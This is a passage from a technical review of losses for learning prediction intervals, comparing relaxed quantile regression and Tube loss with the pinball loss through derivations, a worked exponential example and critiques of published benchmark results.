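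The loss is sensitive to extreme outcomes because it relies on the mean. If the outcome in the example rises from 35 to 45, the loss rises from 100 to 420, while the interval score rises only from 70 to 170. A high outcome also pushes both bounds upwards. With an interval from 0 to 1, a 90% target and an outcome of 3, the slope of the loss is −2.7 for the upper bound and −1.8 for the lower one. The pinball loss at levels 0.05 and 0.95 would have slopes of −0.95 for the upper bound and −0.05 for the lower one, even if the outcome were 300.

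Swapping a and b leaves κ unchanged, so the model can always take the smaller output as the lower bound. Pouplin and colleagues present this as a way to avoid quantile crossing. It prevents inverted intervals, but if the outputs swap order as an input changes, the interval still shrinks to zero width where they meet, as it does when a forecaster sorts crossed quantiles.

Pouplin and colleagues also wrongly state that the absolute gap between the true coverage and the target averages zero for any sample size. This would require the coverage to equal the target every time. Their proof treats the bounds as if the forecaster had chosen them without seeing the sample. Bounds fitted to a sample tend to cover a smaller share of new data than of that sample, with this loss as with the pinball loss.

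### A width penalty that cancels itself

To get narrower intervals, Pouplin and colleagues add λ(b − a)²/2 to the loss. This penalty would lower coverage by 2λ, so they raise the target in the loss from 1−α to 1−α+2λ.

The correction has a curious consequence, which the paper does not mention. Raising the target adds 2λκ to the loss. If M is the midpoint of the interval, then κ = (y − M)² − (b − a)²/4, and

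2λκ + λ(b − a)²/2 = 2λ(y − M)²

The penalty on width disappears, leaving a squared-error penalty that pulls the midpoint towards the mean. This can still narrow the interval, because a long upper tail puts the midpoint of the unpenalised interval too high. But λ then sets the interval's position, much as a choice of quantile levels would, and too large a value moves it too far.

The penalty can also target the correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome, as Feldman and colleagues had proposed. A forecaster with the right coverage for every input would show no such correlation. Pouplin and colleagues tested this penalty on nine datasets, with both their own loss and the pinball loss. The correlation was 25% to 89% lower with their loss on eight datasets and 46% higher on the ninth. A correlation of zero does not prove that coverage is right for every input.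 They also note that better conditional coverage usually requires wider intervals.

### Tube loss

Anand and colleagues wanted a loss that grows in proportion to the error, like the pinball loss, so that extreme outcomes would matter less. Tube loss divides the interval at a split point

s = a + r(b − a)

where the forecaster chooses r between 0 and 1. The loss is then

| Position of the outcome | Loss |
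|---|---|
| Above b | (1 − α)(y − b) |
| Between s and b | α(b − y) |
| Between a and s | α(y − a) |
| Below a | (1 − α)(a − y) |

Each outcome affects only the bound on its own side of the split. For outcomes above s, the loss is the pinball loss of b at level 1−α. For outcomes below s, it is the pinball loss of a at level α. If the split stayed where it was, the best upper bound would therefore be the 1−α quantile of the outcomes above it, and the best lower bound the α quantile of those below:

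P(Y > b) = α P(Y > s)

P(Y < a) = α P(Y < s)

These add up to a total miss rate of α for any r. Anand and colleagues state the same result as ratios of counts in a large sample.

The two conditions also imply that the lower bound is the quantile at level αF(s) and the upper bound is the quantile at level αF(s) + 1 − α, so choosing r indirectly chooses the pair of levels. A smaller r lowers the split and therefore both levels, which is useful when the outcome has a long upper tail. With a flexible model, the pair can vary by input, which fixed quantiles do not allow.

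When coverage on the validation data is above the target, Anand and colleagues add a width penalty, δ|b − a|, to the loss. The penalty adds δ to the miss rate on each side, so in large samples coverage falls by 2δ. They first choose r, then raise δ until coverage falls to the target. They report that the bounds never cross in practice, although the loss does not prevent it. Their kernel software adds the width penalty only once the upper bound is above the lower one.

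### The default settings on a skewed outcome

The exponential distribution with a mean of 1 is a simple test of what the two losses do before any tuning. Neither paper works through this case, but the intervals follow from the conditions above. For relaxed quantile regression without a penalty, the bounds must satisfy

e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ = 0.9 and a e⁻ᵃ = b e⁻ᵇ

where the second equation comes from requiring the mean inside the interval to be 1. For Tube loss, the exponential distribution has the convenient property that the outcomes above any point follow the same distribution, shifted up to that point. The upper bound is therefore always 2.303 above the split, and the width is 2.303/(1 − r).

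| 90% interval | Bounds | Width | Misses below | Misses above | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 to 2.30 | 2.30 | 0% | 10% | 4.30 |
| Equal-tailed | 0.05 to 3.00 | 2.94 | 5% | 5% | 3.97 |
| Relaxed, no penalty | 0.08 to 3.93 | 3.85 | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.31 |
| Tube loss, r = 0.5 | 0.10 to 4.70 | 4.61 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 4.88 |
| Tube loss, r = 0.1 | 0.02 to 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.4% | 7.6% | 4.08 |

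With their default settings, both losses give wider intervals than a pair of fixed quantiles. The intervals leave out common outcomes near zero and include rare ones far into the upper tail. At r = 0.5, the Tube interval is exactly twice as wide as the shortest interval.

Tuning reverses this, and at r = 0.1 the Tube interval is 13% narrower than the equal-tailed one. Relaxed quantile regression with the corrected penalty gives the equal-tailed interval at λ of about 0.1 and the shortest interval at about 0.76. At larger λ, the lower bound falls below zero and the width rises again, towards 2.61. Any reduction in width therefore comes from the tuning, and a forecaster could tune the levels of two ordinary quantiles in the same way. For example, pinball loss at levels 0.024 and 0.924 gives the same interval as Tube loss at r = 0.1.

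### The jump in Tube loss

Tube loss has a further complication when r is not 0.5. An outcome just above the split costs α(1 − r)(b − a), while one just below costs αr(b − a). At r = 0.3 the first is more than twice the second. Moving a bound also moves the split, so some outcomes change from one price to the other, and the conditions for the true minimum need an extra term. Working it out for both bounds gives a total miss rate of

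α [1 + (1 − 2r)² (b − a) f(s)]

where f(s) is the density at the split. The extra part is never negative, so at any finite minimum the interval covers less than 1−α unless r = 0.5 or no outcomes fall near the split.

For the exponential distribution at r = 0.3, the interval that satisfies the simpler conditions runs from 0.07 to 3.36, covers 90% of outcomes and has an expected loss of 0.106. The best finite interval near it runs from 0.11 to 4.45, covers 88.3% and has a loss of 0.100. An interval that starts at the 0.1 quantile and has no upper limit has an even lower loss, 0.095. An infinite upper bound puts every outcome below the split, where the loss does not depend on how far away the upper bound is. At r = 0.1, the best finite interval covers only 79%.

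Gradient descent avoids this problem because each step uses only the slope of the loss for each outcome on its current side of the split, and leaves out the jump that occurs when an outcome changes sides. It can therefore settle where the simpler conditions hold and coverage is right. Anand and colleagues acknowledge the jump and say it caused no trouble in their experiments. But it could mislead anyone who uses Tube loss on validation data to decide when to stop training or which r to use, because a worse interval may have a lower loss.

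The published proof of coverage does not handle the jump adequately. It moves the bounds by an amount so small that no outcome changes sides, and it drops any outcome exactly on the split as a negligible share of the sample. But the permitted move shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so its total effect over n outcomes is no larger than the jump from a single outcome, and that outcome can't be ignored. This problem does not arise at r = 0.5, where there is no jump.

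### Experiments with skewed noise

The published simulations are consistent with the exponential example. For 80% intervals with noise from a truncated normal distribution, Pouplin and colleagues report a width of 1.61 for quantile regression and 1.72 for their own loss without a penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the width to 1.50, about 7% narrower than with quantile regression. With symmetric noise, all three methods gave a width of 0.26.

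Anand and colleagues trained a kernel model on 500 points whose noise had a long upper tail, drawn from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and shifted to a mean of zero. At r = 0.5, the 80% intervals had a width of 6.47 and covered 79% of outcomes. Lowering r to 0.1 cut the width by 21.8%, to about 5.06, with little change in coverage. Part of that reduction came from the r = 0.5 intervals being too wide, since the true equal-tailed interval for this noise has a width of only 5.67. The tuned interval is about 11% narrower than the true equal-tailed one, and the shortest possible interval has a width of about 4.6.

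They also compared Tube loss with separately fitted quantiles on this kind of noise, this time for 60% intervals.

| Method | Setting | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | Levels 0.20 and 0.80 | 59% | 3.62 |
| Pinball loss | Levels 0.30 and 0.90 | 59% | 4.66 |
| Pinball loss | Levels 0.35 and 0.95 | 58% | 5.54 |
| Tube loss | r = 0.3 | 60% | 3.50 |
| Tube loss | r = 0.2 | 60% | 3.17 |

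The settings determined the result of this comparison. Tube loss used values of r that move the interval down, to where this noise is densest, while the quantile pairs were either equal-tailed or moved up. The comparison left out an obvious pair, the 0.05 and 0.65 quantiles. Their true values for this noise are only 2.93 apart, so that pair could well have beaten both Tube intervals.

Two other simulations are also questionable. In the one comparing Tube loss with the quality-driven loss, the noise was spread evenly from −1 to 1. Anand and colleagues report that the 95% Tube intervals averaged 1.78 wide and covered 95% of outcomes. But an interval that wide can contain at most 89% of outcomes spread evenly over 2 units, so one of the figures or the description of the noise is probably wrong, unless the test sample was very small.

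The other simulation tested the effect of adding 60 outliers, with outcomes ten times their normal size, to a sample of 3,000. The relaxed bounds moved far from the true ones and crossed, while the Tube bounds stayed close to the true ones. The formulas predict this, but the comparison was uneven because Tube loss used r = 0.3 while the relaxed loss had its own tuning parameter set to zero.

### Twelve benchmark datasets

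Pouplin and colleagues tested their own loss, relaxed quantile regression, on the same twelve datasets as the search for the narrowest pair of quantiles. It gave the narrowest 90% intervals, or came within a standard error of them, on nine datasets, compared with eight for two fixed quantiles. Anand and colleagues later added Tube loss to the comparison. Their figures for the other methods match those in the earlier paper, so their table adds no new test of relaxed quantile regression. Each cell gives coverage and then average width.

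| Dataset | Tube loss | Relaxed, with penalty | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 89.3%, 0.49 | 88.9%, 0.51 | 90.5%, 0.51 |
| Wine | 91.2%, 0.26 | 90.2%, 0.33 | 90.0%, 0.28 |
| Power | 90.3%, 0.04 | 89.3%, 0.07 | 89.9%, 0.06 |
| Yacht | 89.3%, 0.16 | 90.3%, 0.33 | 91.5%, 0.32 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 89.0%, 0.42 | 89.3%, 0.42 | 91.9%, 0.50 |
| Protein | 92.2%, 1.68 | 88.5%, 1.50 | 90.4%, 1.61 |
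| Boston | 91.6%, 0.44 | 88.1%, 0.40 | 86.7%, 0.38 |
| Energy | 90.1%, 0.23 | 89.7%, 0.23 | 93.1%, 0.29 |
| Sulfur | 92.0%, 1.06 | 88.9%, 1.02 | 88.3%, 1.05 |
| CPU activity | 91.0%, 0.44 | 89.1%, 0.44 | 88.9%, 0.41 |
| Concrete | 91.1%, 0.46 | 88.7%, 0.47 | 87.8%, 0.44 |
| Naval | 91.0%, 0.02 | 88.8%, 0.03 | 88.3%, 0.02 |

Before rounding, the pinball loss covered 89.97% on the wine data, just short of the target.

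Relaxed quantile regression shows no clear advantage over the pinball loss. Its average interval was narrower on four datasets and wider on seven. On three of the four where it was narrower, the pinball intervals covered between 1.9 and 3.4 percentage points more. Pouplin and colleagues also tested coverage targets of 70% and 30% on nine datasets. The pinball intervals were narrower on eight of them, but on some datasets they fell well short of the intended coverage.

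Anand and colleagues count nine wins for Tube loss and three for the pinball loss. By their rule, the method with the narrowest intervals wins, among those that cover at least 90% on average. Tube loss covered 89.32% on the yacht data, so the pinball loss should win there, making the count eight to four. The rule looks harsh in this case, because the shortfall is small and the Tube intervals were half as wide as the pinball intervals. But it helps Tube loss on the Boston, sulfur, CPU, concrete and naval data, where the pinball intervals were as narrow or narrower and lost only because their coverage was below 90%.

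The methods' interval widths are not directly comparable because their coverage differs. If the errors were normal, widening the pinball intervals on the Boston data to match Tube loss's coverage would increase their width from 0.38 to about 0.44, the same as Tube loss's. On the concrete data, the same adjustment gives the pinball intervals a width of 0.48, compared with 0.46 for Tube loss. Under Pouplin and colleagues' rule, which accepts coverage within 2.5 points of the target, Tube loss would have the narrowest or joint narrowest intervals on seven datasets.

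Tube loss also had the advantage of more tuning. Anand and colleagues tuned r and δ for each dataset, while the pinball network kept its levels at 0.05 and 0.95. On the concrete data they also changed the batch size and the number of training rounds, which the original protocol held fixed. On the power data the penalty δ was 0.1, which should lower coverage by 20 percentage points in a large sample, yet the intervals covered 90%. Either the network would have covered nearly every observation without the penalty, or the software scales the penalty differently from the published formula.

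On the Servo data (167 observations), raising the penalty parameter δ lowered validation coverage from 82% to the 80% target and narrowed the test intervals by about 44%. With normal errors, the same drop in coverage would narrow them by only about 4%. Either the original intervals were badly placed, or the test set of about 17 observations was too small to measure the reduction.

### Time series and wind speed

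The six time series on which Anand and colleagues measured training times also allow a comparison of the 95% intervals themselves.

| Series | Tube loss: coverage | Tube loss: width | Pinball loss: width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity production | 95% | 17.02 | 18.23 |
| Sunspots | 95% | 113.98 | 121.09 |
| Wave height | 96% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Temperature | 94% | 15.56 | 24.82 |
| Daily births | 96% | 28.09 | 28.20 |
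| Beer production | 95% | 42.91 | 134.8 |

They count Tube loss as better on every series except temperature, where its coverage missed the target by a percentage point. Another table in the same paper gives that coverage as 95%.

The widths differ by less than 7% on three series and by a factor of three on beer production. Choosing different levels is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Anand and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for the pinball networks on that series, so poor training is a more likely reason. The pinball levels were 0.03 and 0.98 throughout, while r and δ varied. The paper reports no repeated runs for these series. The daily births series has 365 observations, about 110 of them for testing, so sampling error alone would move the measured coverage by about two points in either direction.

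The wind-speed test is more informative. It uses 26,304 hourly observations from San Francisco and reserves the last 30% for testing. It also pairs the losses with the same three kinds of network: a temporal convolutional network (TCN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU).

| Network | Tube loss: coverage | Width | Pinball loss: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 95.4% | 4.56 | 94.3% | 4.91 |
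| LSTM | 95.6% | 4.63 | 95.9% | 5.41 |
| GRU | 95.1% | 4.86 | 95.1% | 4.96 |

Tube loss gave intervals 2% to 14% narrower in all three cases, with similar or higher coverage in two of them. This is the best evidence for tube loss in the forecasting tests, though it still had the tuning advantage. The ranking of the other methods is less useful. A mixture density network, which predicts a weighted combination of distributions, covered 94.9% with a width of 4.62, but ranked tenth out of twelve because it missed the coverage target by 0.1 points. A model with intervals a third wider ranked above it.

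### Comparing widths at equal coverage

Conformal calibration makes the comparison of interval widths fairer because it brings both methods close to the same coverage. Anand and colleagues applied it to separately trained quantile networks and to Tube loss on nine datasets, with a coverage target of 90% and ten random splits per dataset.

| Dataset | Pinball: coverage | Width | Tube: coverage | Width |
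|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 90% | 17.11 | 91% | 19.89 |
| Bike | 90% | 192.51 | 90% | 171.77 |
| Star | 90% | 1,022 | 90% | 983 |
| Community | 90% | 0.43 | 91% | 0.47 |
| Facebook | 91% | 18.51 | 90% | 17.78 |
| Boston | 89% | 9.38 | 92% | 13.12 |
| Naval | 90% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.02 |
| Yacht | 86% | 2.37 | 90% | 2.47 |
| Auto MPG | 92% | 10.03 | 93% | 9.90 |

Each method had the narrower intervals on four datasets, and they tied on the naval data. Anand and colleagues agree that neither was consistently better. Tube loss no longer had the advantage it showed on the concrete and Boston data in the earlier benchmark, and on the Boston data its intervals were 40% wider, though they varied a lot between splits. If learning both bounds with one loss made the underlying intervals much better, the difference should have remained after calibration.

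Neither paper reports interval scores in its main comparisons. This is partly defensible, because the interval score favours equal tails and these losses are not designed to produce them. But choosing r, δ or λ to minimise average width favours intervals that cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. A better test would compare widths separately for groups of similar inputs, with the same coverage in each group.

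As with the shortest interval, the two bounds alone do not show the chance of a miss on each side. Besher and colleagues note in their survey that training with losses of this kind takes little compute but does not recover the full distribution. A forecaster who later wanted a median or a different coverage would have to train again.

For a linear or kernel model, the pinball loss is convex, so any minimum the optimiser finds is the lowest one. Relaxed quantile regression and Tube loss, which learn both bounds at once, are not convex, so their results can depend on where training starts. *Uncertainty Quantification in SVM prediction* (Anand, 2025) reviews interval methods for support vector machines, a family of kernel models, and finds that only two of them are sure to reach the best solution. Anand helped to develop Tube loss, so the review is not an independent test of it. The paper also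 proposes a new method that is meant to reach the best solution with fewer active terms in the model. This method fits two quantiles separately, solving a linear programme for each.
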